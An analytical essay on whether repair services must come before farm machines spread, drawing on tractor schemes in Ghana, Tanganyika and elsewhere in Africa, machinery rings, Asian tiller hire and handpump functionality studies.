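Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that 40% or more of American tractors did some work for hire on other farms, and owners of small farms were the most likely to offer it. German farmers later organised a similar service among themselves, the *Maschinenring*, or machinery ring, which gives members the use of machines they do not each own. A local coordinator arranges bookings, payment and maintenance. The first ring began in Bavaria in 1958, as farmers struggled with the cost of post-war machinery. Germany now has about 230 rings with some 178,000 member farms.

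In *Beyond equipment provision*, Braun, Seckin and Lehmann (2026) studied what happened when the German organisation took the model to Senegal in 2018 and Kenya in 2021. They interviewed seven people who had worked on the projects or were connected with them, but no farmers. Lehmann works for the German rings' association, and most of the figures are the organisers' own estimates.

The rings did better in Senegal than in Kenya, even though Kenya had better roads and mobile payments. The Senegalese rings covered about 40% of their costs after four or five years, while the Kenyan rings covered about 10% after four. The Kenyan rings had around 8,000 registered members, of whom perhaps 10 to 20% were active. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the partner organizations. In Senegal, a single Catholic charity, Caritas, brought the rings to farmers and took responsibility for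 early problems. In Kenya, several aid agencies competed for the same farmers, and one of them donated two tractors in the middle of the project.

Gifts seem to have particularly harmed maintenance. One organiser in Senegal recalled that people who had been given a mill by an earlier project would report that it was broken and wait for the next donation. The rings agreed to look at such mills but charged for repairs and use from then on. Several interviewees blamed these expectations on the long history of aid rather than on the farmers, who had learned that another machine would probably come.

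The organisers also found that a ring can serve only villages within about 10 to 30 km and needs at least 100 active members to cover its fixed costs. They estimate that a national network takes five to seven years to build before it can run without much subsidy, while donors usually pay for two or three. Many of the machines were mills and donkey-drawn seeders, so the results apply less to tractors, which are heavier and harder to repair.

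### Machines first, repair close behind

In the United States, repair capacity grew alongside the tractor, usually a few years behind it. Implement dealers existed before tractors did, but Crozier could not get his tractor serviced in 1916, and the laws came three years later, when thousands of farmers already had the same complaint. German farmers set up the first machinery ring only after the war, when machines were already straining their budgets. In both countries, farmers were using tractors before a complete maintenance system existed.

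Horses are probably one reason American farmers could manage until repair services caught up with tractors. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode explain this mainly by the jobs that tractors could not yet do, but a farmer with a team of horses could also keep ploughing while he waited for a part. A farmer in northern Ghana who depends on a hired tractor has only hand labour to fall back on when it breaks down, and that is too slow. A delay of a few years in repair services could therefore do him far more harm than it did an American farmer in 1920.

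## Why did Africa's early tractor schemes collapse?

American farmers bought their own tractors and put up with poor repair service until dealers and mechanics caught up. In much of Africa between the 1940s and the 1980s, colonial and then independent governments imported the tractors, hired the drivers and ran the workshops. Most of these schemes collapsed and left broken machines behind, which is one reason people expect machines in Africa to fail for lack of repair. But the broken machines are weak evidence that poor repair caused the collapse, because an owner who loses money on every hectare also stops paying for repairs.

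### Groundnuts in Tanganyika

The most famous failure came before independence. Britain was short of cooking fat after the war, and in 1946 Frank Samuel, head of Unilever's trading company in Africa, proposed growing groundnuts by machine in British-run Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania. A three-man mission under John Wakefield, a former director of agriculture there, toured the region for about nine weeks. Early in 1947 the British government adopted the mission's plan to clear about 1.3 million hectares of bush, mostly in Tanganyika, for roughly £24 million.

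The plan called for planting about 60,000 hectares in the first season, but crews planted fewer than 4,000. New heavy tractors were scarce, so buyers took army surplus, some of it from dumps in the Philippines, and many machines arrived worn out. Parts for the mixed fleet were hard to find. The workshop at Kongwa, the first site, was not ready for the number of breakdowns, and most drivers were new to the work. By the usual accounts, about two-thirds of the tractors were out of action by the autumn of 1947.

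Besides its repair problems, Kongwa was a bad place to grow groundnuts. The soil wore down the ploughs and baked so hard in the dry season that crews struggled to lift the nuts. The rains were short and unreliable, and the planners had few rainfall records. Yields on the cleared land fell well below the plan, and in January 1951 the government wrote off about £36 million. Better workshops would have cleared more land sooner, but the crop would still have lost money. Britain, which owned the scheme, could afford mechanics, since it spent far more than the original budget.

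### Ghana's tractor stations

Ghana is a better test, because private owners there were ploughing alongside the state. *Agricultural Mechanization in Ghana*, by Diao and Takeshima, compiles figures from studies of the 1980s and 1990. In the 1960s the Ministry of Agriculture owned and ran 1,500 tractors at 32 district stations in the savannah. The stations cleared land, ploughed and harvested for farmers, who paid between 3% and 74% of the cost, depending on the job. In the 1970s the ministry focused on rice in the north, where it also ran about 60 combine harvesters.

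Only about 40% of the government's tractors were serviceable, and each of those ploughed 12 to 18 hectares a year, compared with up to 240 hectares for a privately owned tractor.

These figures give a rough idea of how much repair could have achieved. Suppose a station had ten tractors, of which four worked and ploughed 15 hectares each, or 60 hectares in total. If mechanics had kept all ten running, the station would have ploughed 150 hectares, two and a half times as much. But the best private tractors each ploughed 16 times as much as a working station tractor, so one of them would still have ploughed more than all ten.

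The 240 hectares is a best case, so the true gap was smaller, though probably still large. Even the loss-making owners in the 2013 survey by Houssou and colleagues averaged 63 hectares, about four times the figure for a working state tractor.

A "serviceable" tractor could also lose time to breakdowns. Earlier figures for northern Ghana imply that a tractor can plough about 4 hectares a day, so 15 hectares is less than four days' work in a 45-day season. If each repair took 20 days, as in the thin ecosystem of the uptime example, breakdowns alone could explain this only if the tractor failed about once every two days of work. Badly worn machines might fail that often, but other things were clearly wrong as well.

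*Agricultural mechanization in sub-Saharan Africa* (Mrema, Baker and Kahan, 2008), a review for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists several reasons. Government hire schemes across the region ran short of money, served small and scattered farms, and maintained their tractors poorly. Civil service rules gave drivers little reason to work long hours, and a driver who took weekends off would have missed about 13 of the season's 45 days. An article in Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, reports that Ghana imported 10,000 tractors between the 1960s and the 1980s and eventually abandoned most of them. It attributes this to a lack of operators, technicians, fuel and spare parts, only some of which are matters of repair.

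The stations' low fees also weakened the incentive to repair tractors. In Daum and Birner's accounts, a private owner earns about $20 from each extra hectare, so he has a good reason to track down a missing part. A station that charged 3% of the cost of a job lost money on nearly every hour a tractor worked, so getting a tractor back into the field added to the ministry's costs.

### Thirty failures and two culprits

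Ghana's experience was common. According to an article in The Conversation, most of the 30 mechanization schemes set up in sub-Saharan Africa before 1980 collapsed. The article attributes the collapses to a lack of parts, operators and technicians, and to rent seeking, in which people use public office or connections to collect money they have not earned.

The count almost certainly comes from a 1987 World Bank book by Bigot, Binswanger and Pingali, *Agricultural mechanization and the evolution of farming systems in sub-Saharan Africa*. They interviewed farmers at fifty sites in ten countries. Diao, Silver and Takeshima (2017), in *Agricultural Mechanization in Africa*, credit them with the finding that 30 government schemes between 1945 and 1987 consistently failed. But in this version, the schemes failed mainly because farmers did not want the service, and poor management made things worse.

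People who blame repair problems and people who blame weak demand therefore seem to be citing the same schemes. The count cannot settle the argument, because both sides would expect the schemes to fail. It is also weak evidence about tractors in general, since most of Africa's tractors were never in these schemes. Mrema and colleagues cite an estimate that all the government hire schemes south of the Sahara had fewer than 3,000 tractors between 1945 and 1980. That estimate may be too low, since Ghana's ministry alone had 1,500.

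John de Wilde, an economist at the World Bank, wrote in 1967 that in many cases nobody could easily tell whether mechanization had failed because it was bound to lose money or because of avoidable technical and managerial mistakes. Mrema and colleagues quote him and conclude that it is still hard to say.

### When is land worth ploughing?

The demand explanation starts from how people farm where land is plentiful. A family clears a plot, crops it for a year or two, and then leaves it fallow for many years while the bush grows back and the soil recovers. Clearing leaves stumps in the ground, and a plough cannot work among them. As the population grows or markets improve, farmers shorten the fallow. The stumps rot, grassy weeds take over and the soil hardens, so hoeing becomes much more work. Farmers don't have a strong reason to use oxen or a tractor until then.

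Hans Ruthenberg, who studied the history of tropical farming, put a number on this point. His R-value is the percentage of farmland that farmers harvest in a given year:

R = 100 × harvested area / (cropland + fallow).

Land that is cropped for one year and rested for two has an R-value of 33. Ruthenberg concluded that mechanized land preparation would not take hold below that level. Ghana's national R-value stayed mostly below 33 until the late 1990s and reached 40 to 43 in the late 2000s. If the threshold is right, the ministry built its stations about thirty years too early.

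The wage argument is that hiring a tractor makes sense only if it costs less than the labour it replaces. If a tractor saves a farmer 20 days of hired labour on a hectare and its owner charges $41, the fee in Daum and Birner's accounts, a day's labour must cost more than about $2 for the farmer to save money. Wages usually rise when people leave farming for other jobs, which happened late in Ghana. After adjusting for inflation, men's wages for clearing land rose from 1.18 cedis in 1991 to 1.39 in 1998 and 4.55 in 2012. These figures start after the stations had closed, so they cannot show how cheap labour was in the 1960s. But private tractor ownership also grew in the 2000s, which fits the argument.

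In Ghana, land use became more intensive and wages rose over roughly the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Evidence from other countries suggests that intensive land use is not enough. Diao and Takeshima cite 2016 work by Binswanger and Savastano, which found that farmers in much of Ethiopia, Kenya and the West African savannah now crop their land permanently, yet only a few of these areas have taken up ploughing with animals or tractors. In 2017 Binswanger, who had co-written the 1987 book, argued that the state of the farming system no longer sufficiently explained slow mechanization in some African countries. Diao and Takeshima still treat the threshold as a necessary condition, but look to wages for much of the rest of the explanation.

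A national average is also only a rough guide to what farmers in one district want. Some private owners were ploughing up to 240 hectares while Ghana's average was still below the threshold. Large regional differences remained in 2015–16, when 88.5% of crop-growing households in the Upper West region used farm machinery, compared with 18% in the neighbouring Upper East, where farms are smaller and people have long ploughed with oxen.

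### Tractors that looked cheaper than they were

Government policy also hid the full cost of tractors. Ghana's official exchange rate overvalued its currency, so imports were artificially cheap for anyone who could buy foreign money at that rate. Suppose the official rate was one cedi to the dollar when a cedi was worth only a third of a dollar. A $10,000 tractor would then cost its buyer 10,000 cedis instead of 30,000. Large rice farms in the north bought tractors on such terms, and the government also supported the price of their rice and restricted rice imports.

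Cheap imports of this kind probably discouraged repair, because replacing an old tractor becomes more attractive than fixing it when a new one costs a fraction of its real price. An overvalued currency also tends to leave a country short of foreign money, so buyers of spare parts have to compete with everyone else for import permits.

Ghana began dismantling these arrangements in 1983, with guidance from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Devaluation made tractors much more expensive, and budget cuts eventually closed the state hire service. Machinery use fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Diao and Takeshima call this a correction from a level the country could never have sustained. Their reading fits the demand explanation, since few farmers wanted tractors at the real price. However, devaluation also raised the price of imported parts, so some private owners may have stopped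 using their machines because they could no longer afford repairs.

Subsidies alone do not make mechanization fail. According to Mrema and colleagues, India subsidised tractors through research, tax breaks and fuel, and the Philippines subsidised credit and fuel. Sub-Saharan Africa had 3.3 times as many tractors as India in 1961, but by 2000 India had 6.9 times as many as sub-Saharan Africa. The important difference seems to be who owned the machines. In India, private farmers bought the tractors and hired them out to their neighbours, so they lost money when a tractor stood idle, whereas at Ghana's stations the ministry bore that loss.

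Politicians may also have had reasons to prefer buying tractors to maintaining them. The article in The Conversation argues that governments like to hand out machines because they can direct them to influential supporters and get press coverage. Training mechanics is less useful for rewarding supporters, because a mechanic serves whoever turns up. The evidence comes mainly from Ghana's later subsidised centres, 82% of which were in districts aligned with the ruling party. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all districts the party held.

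Government policy could also hurt private hire. *Mechanization Policies & Strategies in Tanzania* describes larger farmers who could own tractors or oxen and plough for their smaller neighbours. These farmers were active in the 1960s, but many gave up farming or cut back under the socialist policies of the 1970s. Their numbers grew again after the government changed course in 1980. A shortage of mechanics would not easily explain a fall and recovery that followed policy so closely.

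### What Ghana's private owners rule out

Some private owners in Ghana ploughed a lot of land with their tractors while the state's tractors did badly, which is evidence that bad management was to blame. A simple lack of mechanics and parts should have hurt both about equally, because they depended on the same ports and roads and, to some extent, the same mechanics. If the problem had simply been that nobody wanted ploughing, the private owners should have been idle too.

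The comparison is not entirely fair to the ministry. Private owners could choose where to work, while a station had to serve its whole district, including places where few farmers wanted a plough. Some private owners were large farmers with plenty of land of their own, and cheap imports also helped them. Low demand could therefore explain part of the gap, but the published figures do not show how often the stations' tractors stood idle for lack of customers and how often they were waiting for parts while farmers queued.

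Still, much of the poor repair at the stations seems to have resulted from how the government ran them. It charged too little to pay for parts, and nobody at a station lost money when a tractor stopped. Private owners in the same country had the income and the incentive to get their tractors fixed. Whether the local supply of parts and mechanics is enough to keep tractors running can therefore depend on who owns them.

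Difficulty getting repairs could also have kept the number of private tractor owners in Ghana small, but the country's figures don't show whether it did, because they measure the work that each tractor did. The wider record is more worrying. The countries south of the Sahara, excluding southern Africa, had 34,400 tractors in 1961 and 107,500 in 2000. Mrema and colleagues note that without Nigeria, Kenya and Angola the number hardly grew, which for the remaining countries is close to a stall in the strict sense.

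The fall in Africa's tractors per hectare after 1980 is weaker evidence than it first seemed. South Africa alone fell from 173,000 tractors in 1980 to 72,300 in 2000, mainly because its large farms switched to fewer, more powerful machines.

Some machines spread through the same places with much less government help, including the hammer mills for grain, cassava graters and crop sprayers that Mrema and colleagues mention. Mills and graters also break down, but their owners can earn money outside the ploughing season and do not need a mechanic to travel to a distant field. Their spread suggests that owners usually found some way to get a machine repaired if it earned enough.

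### Why the FAO thinks machines still stand idle

In 2008 Mrema and colleagues advised African governments not to run tractor hire services again. They argued that where mechanization had succeeded, supply and support services had grown in response to demand, usually starting with medium and large farms. On this view, repair shops open where farmers can pay for repairs, so a government that wants more mechanics should first make farming more profitable.

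In February 2026 Bechdol, the FAO's deputy head, put more weight on support. She blames the idle machines on the approach, not on African farmers. In her account, governments and donors shipped in large machines that suited flat fields and industrial supply chains, often without finding out what farmers needed. Most of the region's food comes from farms of under two hectares. The projects were short and came without finance, training or repair services, and they routinely left women out of machine hire, leasing and training, although women do much of the farm work. She wants a permanent, African-owned centre to coordinate national plans and research.

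Bechdol reports that upkeep can cost more than a farm earns. A good mechanic nearby would help in such cases, but if the farm is still too small to pay for the machine, the tractor will lose money even when it is kept running.

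## Does repair have to come before the machines?

Ghana provides some evidence on whether machines can spread before repair services do. After 2003, two streams of tractors entered the country at the same time, and one was much easier to repair than the other.

Over about ten years the government imported some 3,000 new tractors, and private traders brought in about as many used ones, possibly more. Diao and Takeshima describe these traders as small businesspeople with contacts in Europe, who usually deal in other goods too. *Development of Agricultural Mechanization in Ghana* (Cossar, Houssou and Asante-Addo, 2016) describes one in Ejura, a maize-growing district in the centre of the country. He had driven tractors for 25 years before a friend abroad began sending him used ones. He sells eight or nine a year, and they are all Massey Fergusons because his customers want a make whose parts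 they can find.

The government bought its tractors with tied foreign loans, so the make changed from one lender to the next. By 2014 the country had 232 Mahindras, 78 Kubotas and 40 Landinis, according to ministry figures that Daum and Birner cite. The parts dealer in the earlier example needed 50 tractors of one make in his own district.

### The importer who stocked parts

Parts did arrive with the machines in at least one case. In 2007 the Export-Import Bank of India lent Ghana money for tractors, and the government picked a local company to import them. The company brought in 500 Farmtracs over two years. It had no say in the make, model or price, but it expected more orders, so it built a large warehouse and stocked it with parts at its own expense. In 2009 the government took out another Indian loan for John Deere tractors and chose a different company to import them. Diao and Takeshima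 report that the change devalued the first company's stock of parts.

The warehouse made sense only if the number of Farmtracs kept growing. A Farmtrac filter is no use to the owner of a John Deere, so an importer stocks parts for the tractors he expects to sell and those he has already sold. After the new loan cut off his sales, he was supplying a fleet that shrank as tractors broke down. Whoever imports the next make has good reason to stock fewer parts.

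By 2014 owners of state tractors were struggling to find parts, and many tractors had stopped. Of 500 John Deeres that the government had imported a few years earlier, 200 still worked. Japan's aid agency, JICA, surveyed 29 of the government's subsidised service centres for its report *Expert on Smallholder Farmers' Access to Agriculture Mechanization in Ghana* (2015) and found that 37% of tractors were out of use after five or six years. In early 2018 Diao and Takeshima, with four colleagues, toured nine districts and found few of the state's roughly 2,500 earlier tractors in working order.

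Some of the missing tractors had not broken down. Daum and Birner heard that politicians had kept some and that smugglers had taken 50 Mahindras to Burkina Faso, where import taxes are high. In one region, the government gave district authorities tractors to set up nine centres. The centres exist in official documents, but few opened. The number of missing state tractors is therefore higher than the number that failed for lack of parts.

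The two streams also went to different people. Private buyers had usually hired tractors for years before they bought one, and they paid the full price. One Ejura farmer's experience is better evidence on the make itself. He got a John Deere through the government, kept it for two years, and then sold it to buy a Massey Ferguson because parts were easier to get. He is only one farmer, but he had the same land and the same local mechanics throughout. The 2018 team met twelve owners of used tractors who had stayed outside the latest subsidy scheme, and all twelve had a Massey Ferguson. Some owners keep earning from an ageing tractor by moving it from ploughing to carting or to powering a maize sheller.

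### What tractor users saw and officials missed

Daum and Birner's count of unprompted complaints also lets readers compare the 68 people who use, sell, finance or repair tractors with 36 government officials, researchers and aid organisation staff.

| Problem raised | Users, sellers, lenders and mechanics | Officials, researchers and aid staff |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for tractors the state imported | 54% | 17% |
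| Access to mechanics | 40% | 22% |
| Poor copies of original parts | 22% | 0% |
| Fuel shortages | 29% | 0% |
| Frequent breakdowns of state tractors | 19% | 28% |
| Drivers' lack of skill | 29% | 56% |
| Political capture of state tractors | 22% | 47% |

More officials, researchers and aid staff mentioned the breakdowns than the missing parts. They seem to have known that the state's tractors kept failing, but blamed drivers and politics more than a lack of parts. Both explanations could be right, since a bad driver can break a tractor that then stays broken for lack of a part. But a ministry that blames drivers has little reason to stick with the same make of tractor.

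The counts show how many people thought of a problem, but give little indication of how much work they lost because of it. The first group included dealers who compete with the state's imports and could gain from criticising them. However, missing parts also came up in seven of the eight village group sessions, where farmers, owners and mechanics had to agree on each point.

### How a roadside workshop makes mechanics

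In a roadside workshop, a master mechanic trains apprentices, who earn no wage. Daum and Birner found masters with as many as 20 apprentices. If 20 apprentices each stay for three years, one workshop trains nearly seven new mechanics a year, so the number of mechanics can grow quickly wherever there is work for them.

A tractor repair in Ghana usually starts with a phone call. The owner or driver describes the fault, and the mechanic works out the likely cause, the parts he needs, and whether the tractor can reach his shop. During the farming season he mostly travels to the field. Hardly anyone in the country makes tractor parts, so he also takes them from tractors that no longer run.

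The mechanics also migrate. Rain comes at different times in the centre and north of Ghana, so some tractor owners in Ejura plough at home, then truck their tractors north and work there for 45 days or more. Mechanics, welders and parts dealers follow them, settle in the district capitals with their motorbikes and tools, and wait for calls. One district's short season cannot keep many mechanics busy, and migrating partly solves this problem.

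Such workshops teach only what the master knows. A master who has worked mostly on Massey Fergusons can presumably teach less about other makes. Formal training could fill the gap, but very little exists. When Daum and Birner did their research, no public institution in Ghana trained tractor mechanics, and the largest public school for drivers taught two people in 2012 and nobody in 2013. JICA found that the country's skilled instructors were in their late fifties or early sixties and had no successors. Dealers train their own staff, but they have little incentive to teach general skills, because a trained mechanic can leave for a competitor.

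Newer courses look less thorough by comparison. allAfrica's *300 Youth Trained in Farm Machinery Operation to Boost Agric* (2026) describes a two-day course in operation and maintenance that a machinery dealer and its Chinese supplier held for more than 300 young farmers.

Apprenticeship also limits how far repair can develop before the machines arrive. Apprentices learn on broken tractors, so a district needs some tractors before it can train mechanics this way.

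### Why the service centres lost money anyway

The experience of the government's service centres suggests that better repair would not have made the state's tractors profitable, and so that missing repair was not their main problem. Between 2007 and 2011 the government helped private operators set up 89 of these centres to plough for small farmers. The early ones each received about five to seven tractors at a subsidised price, with 10 to 20% down and an interest-free loan.

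Diao and Takeshima report a calculation that a centre had to plough at least 287 hectares a year with each new tractor to match the return on a savings account, the same test that an earlier section applied to used tractors. A tractor can plough only about 180 hectares in the northern season.

So by this test, a northern centre that only ploughed its own district would have lost money even with perfect repair. It could have earned more by shelling maize or by sending tractors to other districts as the rains moved, but hardly any centres sent their tractors elsewhere. Of 136 machinery businesses in one survey, only 38 offered anything besides ploughing, and even those got 80 to 90% of their income from ploughing.

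In practice the centres fell far short. JICA found that most ploughed less than 300 hectares a year with all their tractors together. If such a centre had five tractors and 37% were out of use, the rest would have ploughed at most about 95 hectares each, a third of what they needed. One centre that Daum and Birner visited ploughed 200 hectares with nine tractors in 2008, and 40 hectares with its two working tractors in 2014. It had lost seven tractors to breakdowns, but each working tractor ploughed only about 20 hectares in both years, even in 2008, when the tractors were new.

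Poor management was part of the problem. After JICA's training, only one of twenty centre managers could prepare a profit and loss statement. The loans also encouraged late payment, because they carried no interest and inflation reduced the real value of the debt. Centres from the first round had repaid 17% of what they owed by 2014, and nearly a third of all the centres had paid nothing after the deposit.

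Repair would still have been worth paying for. JICA gave two centres $1,000 each to fix tractors, and reports that one repaired tractor then ploughed more than 180 acres (73 hectares). At the Wa East owner's profit of $20 a hectare, that would earn nearly $1,500, so the repair would have paid for itself within a year. The centre had apparently lacked the cash, and few banks would lend to it. Most centres employed no mechanic, and genuine parts cost more than three times as much as copies.

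An early evaluation could easily have missed all this. One study found that the centres had made tractor services easier to get, but Daum and Birner point out that its data came from 2011, when most of the tractors were still fairly new.

### Nearly everyone uses a tractor, and repair is still slow

By 2015–16 about a third of Ghana's crop-growing households used farm machinery, mostly tractors for ploughing. The share was 2 to 10% in some southern forest regions, where tree stumps and tree crops keep tractors out, and 88.5% in the Upper West, the region that includes Wa East.

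Most of the complaints about slow repair that Daum and Birner collected came from the Upper West, where the regional capital had only one tractor mechanic at the time. Yet farmers there used tractors about as widely as anyone could while the local repair trade was still small, which is probably the strongest evidence from Ghana against the view that repair must come first.

However, wide use does not show that the service is good, because a household counts as a user if a tractor ploughs its field once, even three weeks late. Ghanamma's *Kpenaateng Farmers Appeal for Tractor Services Centres and affordable farm inputs* (October 2026) reported that farmers in one Upper West community were still waiting too long for tractors and feared lower yields. Limited repair services in the Upper West seem to delay farmers and reduce their harvests without keeping them from hiring tractors.

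Ejura, by contrast, had some repair skills early. In 1969 the government and an American investor set up a farm there with more than 5,600 hectares and up to 50 tractors and combine harvesters. The farm declined from the 1980s but left behind mechanics, dealers and farmers who had seen what tractors could do. Ejura now has more tractors relative to its area than any other district in Ghana.

Repair seems to have come first here, but the farm also left cleared land and a maize store, which would have attracted tractors by themselves. Farmers there had acquired 71% of the district's tractors since 2008, more than twenty years after the decline began. Some of these will have replaced older tractors, but the timing suggests that the mechanics alone did not set off the boom, which came when rising wages and growing cities made ploughing profitable.

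### Sending the workshop with the tractor

In 2016 the Ghanaian government tried something close to what Bechdol recommends. It imported 549 tractors of three makes, including Massey Ferguson, from Brazil and sold them at a 60% subsidy. Buyers generally had to pay in full, and first-time buyers had to attend training. Buyers also got a free maintenance service in the first year and two years of parts from the manufacturers, and the government subsidised 12 mobile workshops.

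When the 2018 team visited, the tractors were too new to show whether the package made them last longer. Even with the package, five of the eighteen buyers the team interviewed had already damaged a tractor. In two of those cases the driver had hit a stump in the first few weeks because nobody had walked the field beforehand. Some new owners then stopped ploughing for other people, for fear of more damage. Buyers who had owned tractors before mostly used the new ones for the 800 to 1,000 hours a year that the ministry wanted. The team concluded that how well an owner used a tractor depended most on his experience.

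A mobile workshop also cannot fix a machine that is unsuited to its job. The engines on the imported threshers were too weak for maize, and the harvesters wasted so much rice that farmers stopped using them for that crop.

Commey (2025), in *Government to procure 4,000 machines for Farmers' Service Centres*, reported that the current government planned to equip 50 new centres with more than 660 tractors and 400 combine harvesters, or about 13 tractors and eight combines each. JICA had advised the earlier centres to start with two or three tractors because managers could not cope with five. In July 2026 the finance minister said the government had set aside 551 million cedis to buy 1,840 machines (Rainbow Radio, 2026). By November, builders had finished about 70% of a centre in the Afram Plains, according to Ghanamma's *Agric Minister Inspects the 70% completion of Farmer Service Centre at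 Takoratwene* (2026).

It will take several seasons to tell whether these centres do better. Much will depend on whether the government sticks to a few makes of tractor, and on whether anyone at a centre loses money when one stops working.

Complaints about missing parts continue. The founder of LifeTrac, a tractor built in Ghana, says imported machines sit idle for want of one part, according to B&FT's *Locally-built tractor bets on open designs and pay-by-the-job farming* (2026). He is selling an alternative to those machines, so his claim is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

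### Small engines in Bangladesh, shared tractors in Punjab

Farmers in much of Asia adopted machines faster than farmers in Africa, often on smaller farms. In Bangladesh, mechanization began with irrigation, when the government lifted restrictions on importing small, cheap diesel engines from China and farmers used them to pump water. The government later allowed imports of Chinese power tillers, two-wheeled machines steered from behind, and farmers immediately used the tillers' engines to pump water from their wells too. Diao and Takeshima cite research that attributes the country's rapid mechanization to this use of the same engines for tilling and irrigation.

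The overlap between tillers and pumps probably helped repair as well. A tiller that also pumps water earns money outside the ploughing season, so its owner has more reason to fix it quickly and a mechanic has more work in the slack months. People who had learned to repair pump engines would also have known much of what a tiller needs, so some of the repair skill may have existed before the tillers arrived. This is a guess, because the research on Bangladesh concentrates on import rules and irrigation.

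Price mattered too. Chinese and Thai tillers usually cost 50 to 60% as much as Japanese ones, which sell in South and Southeast Asia only with subsidies. Fewer than 7% of farmers in Bangladesh own a tiller, and most small farmers hire one. The Chinese tillers have a seat, so an operator working for hire can ride from field to field at nearly 30 km an hour, while a Japanese tiller without a seat moves at walking pace.

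Farmers in Indian Punjab share larger machines in the same way. According to a 2013 study that Houssou and colleagues cite, about 40% of them owned a tractor, but all of them used one. Farmers with medium-sized farms in India and Pakistan hired out their tractors for about 700 hours a year, more than half the hours a tractor must work to be economical.

Work from 1971, which Houssou and colleagues also cite, found that tractor hire spread rapidly in Thailand and Malaysia even though tractors were expensive, capital was scarce, farms were small and well-trained mechanics were lacking. A shortage of formally trained mechanics does not show that repair was unavailable, since Ghana's roadside masters are not well trained by that standard either. Much as in Ejura, many of the Asian hire services began as government schemes that later collapsed but often created a demand that private owners went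 on to meet.

Copying the machines is difficult. When the 2018 team asked Ghanaian tractor owners about power tillers, nearly all said the soil in rain-fed areas was too heavy. One cashew grower had bought a tiller that could not work his land, and he abandoned it because nobody would buy it. The team saw no tillers in the rain-fed areas. But at the Kpong irrigation scheme in the Eastern region, where farmers grow rice in wet fields, it saw many in repair shops along the road. Ghana therefore had mechanics for tillers where the machine suited the land.

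### What the successes share, and which places they leave out

Where machines spread, farmers already wanted the work done and could pay for it. In a 2013 survey in Ghana, only 55% of tractor owners who worked for hire could serve everyone who asked. Farmers also chose cheap machines of a common make, and hire services let people with small farms share the cost. *Agricultural Mechanization and Agricultural Transformation* (Diao, Silver and Takeshima, 2016) finds that where African farmers have wanted machines, private businesses have often supplied machines, hire services and repairs.

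On this evidence, a complete repair system does not have to come before the machines. Repair for a familiar machine usually grows with the number in use, and mechanics will travel to it. But the first owners of an unfamiliar make have neither parts nor experienced mechanics, and the Ghanaian state put thousands of owners in that position. Massey Ferguson's own network took decades to build up. It may even owe something to the failed state schemes, although AKADEMIYA2063 (2018) reports that the government imported 5,579 tractors between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, and that 5,016 state tractors lay abandoned in the same period.

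The research also leans towards places where machines spread. Houssou and colleagues surveyed eight districts with relatively many tractor owners. Daum and Birner chose the Upper West because its farming was mechanized enough to study. They interviewed the operators of every service centre still working there, but the others had closed or could not be found, so their count of five working Farmtracs out of 14 probably understates the failures. The four boxed cases in Diao, Silver and Takeshima's paper are all described as success stories in their titles.

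Studies of this kind would miss a district where farmers would pay for ploughing but nobody will risk buying a tractor because nobody nearby can repair it. Hire services make such districts less common because tractors can come from elsewhere. For example, farmers in one Ejura community with no tractor owners hire from the district centre. But tractor owners dislike travelling far to plough small fields, so a remote enough district might get no tractors.

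The best places to look are probably the parts of Ethiopia, Kenya and the West African savannah described in the last section, where farmers crop their land every year but do not plough with animals or tractors. Low wages could explain this just as well as a lack of repair. To tell the two explanations apart, a survey would need to find out what farmers there would pay for ploughing and compare it with the cost of bringing in a tractor and keeping it running.

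## Do pumps, hospital equipment and factories show the same pattern?

Slow repair might be a much bigger problem for tractors than for other machines, because their season is short and they often break down far from a workshop. Village handpumps are a good comparison, because people need them every day and governments have counted hundreds of thousands of them. A borehole with a handpump costs roughly $9,000 to $14,000, about as much as a second-hand tractor in Ghana, though much of that is for drilling.

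### One handpump in four

*Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2019) uses government inventories and survey reports from 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It estimates that the region had 680,000 handpumps in 2015 and that 175,000 of them, or 26%, did not work. The older, widely quoted figure of 36% came from experts' estimates that nobody could check. National rates ranged from 11% in Burkina Faso to 58% in Burundi, although Burundi's figure covers only 229 pumps.

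Each country used its own definition of a broken pump, and one of the main databases counts a pump as working if any water comes out on the day of the visit. Foster and colleagues think that most of their figures understate the problem. RWSN's *Functionality of water supply handpumps in Cameroon (Central Africa)* (2024) reports that about 33% of handpumps across 310 councils were out of action. The 2019 review gave 32% for Cameroon, using data from 2011 to 2015, so there is little sign of improvement.

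Some of these pumps would be out of action even with good repair. In *Beyond ‘functionality’ of handpump-supplied rural water services in developing countries*, Carter and Ross (2016) used a simple model to show that a stock of pumps of mixed ages would rarely have more than about 85% working. On that benchmark, about 11 of the 26 percentage points of pumps out of action are avoidable.

### Age, distance and fees

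The best evidence on how long pumps last comes from Kwale County, on the south coast of Kenya, where a Swedish-backed programme installed hundreds of Afridev pumps, starting in the 1980s. In *Risk factors associated with rural water supply failure*, Foster, Willetts and colleagues (2018) matched 337 of them to their installation records and found out which still worked in 2013. They counted a pump as failed once it had given no water for a year. About 90% of the pumps survived ten years, and about 60% survived 25.

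Other programmes do worse at the start. Murray's *Rural Water Point Functionality* covers 1,805 water points in nine countries, including handpumps, taps and protected springs. Of those built within the previous year, 8% were already not working.

In Kwale, each extra kilometre between a pump and the town that supplied spare parts raised the pump's risk of failure by about 2%, which would compound to nearly 50% over 20 km. But the estimate is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant in a smaller sample where the researchers could also allow for salty water. Remote villages may also be poorer, which could explain part of the effect. Depth and salt mattered too, since deeper pumps work under more strain and people abandon a pump whose water tastes bad.

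*Factors Influencing Water Point Functionality in Liberia* (2025) uses a 2017 government survey of 11,065 Afridev pumps. The odds that a pump worked were 1.25 times as high where a trained mechanic with tools was available as where there was no mechanic. If 75% of pumps worked without a mechanic, about 79% would work with one who had tools. A mechanic without tools made no detectable difference. Pumps within ten minutes of a parts seller were also slightly more likely to work than those more than an hour away.

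The Liberian paper's summary stresses fast repair, but its detailed results are less clear. Pumps repaired within a week had 6.7 times lower odds of working than pumps that had never broken down, and pumps whose repairs took over a year had 7.1 times lower odds. Most of the gap is therefore between pumps that had broken down and pumps that had not. Fast repair may still matter, but pumps that have broken down may also be worse pumps or stand on worse boreholes.

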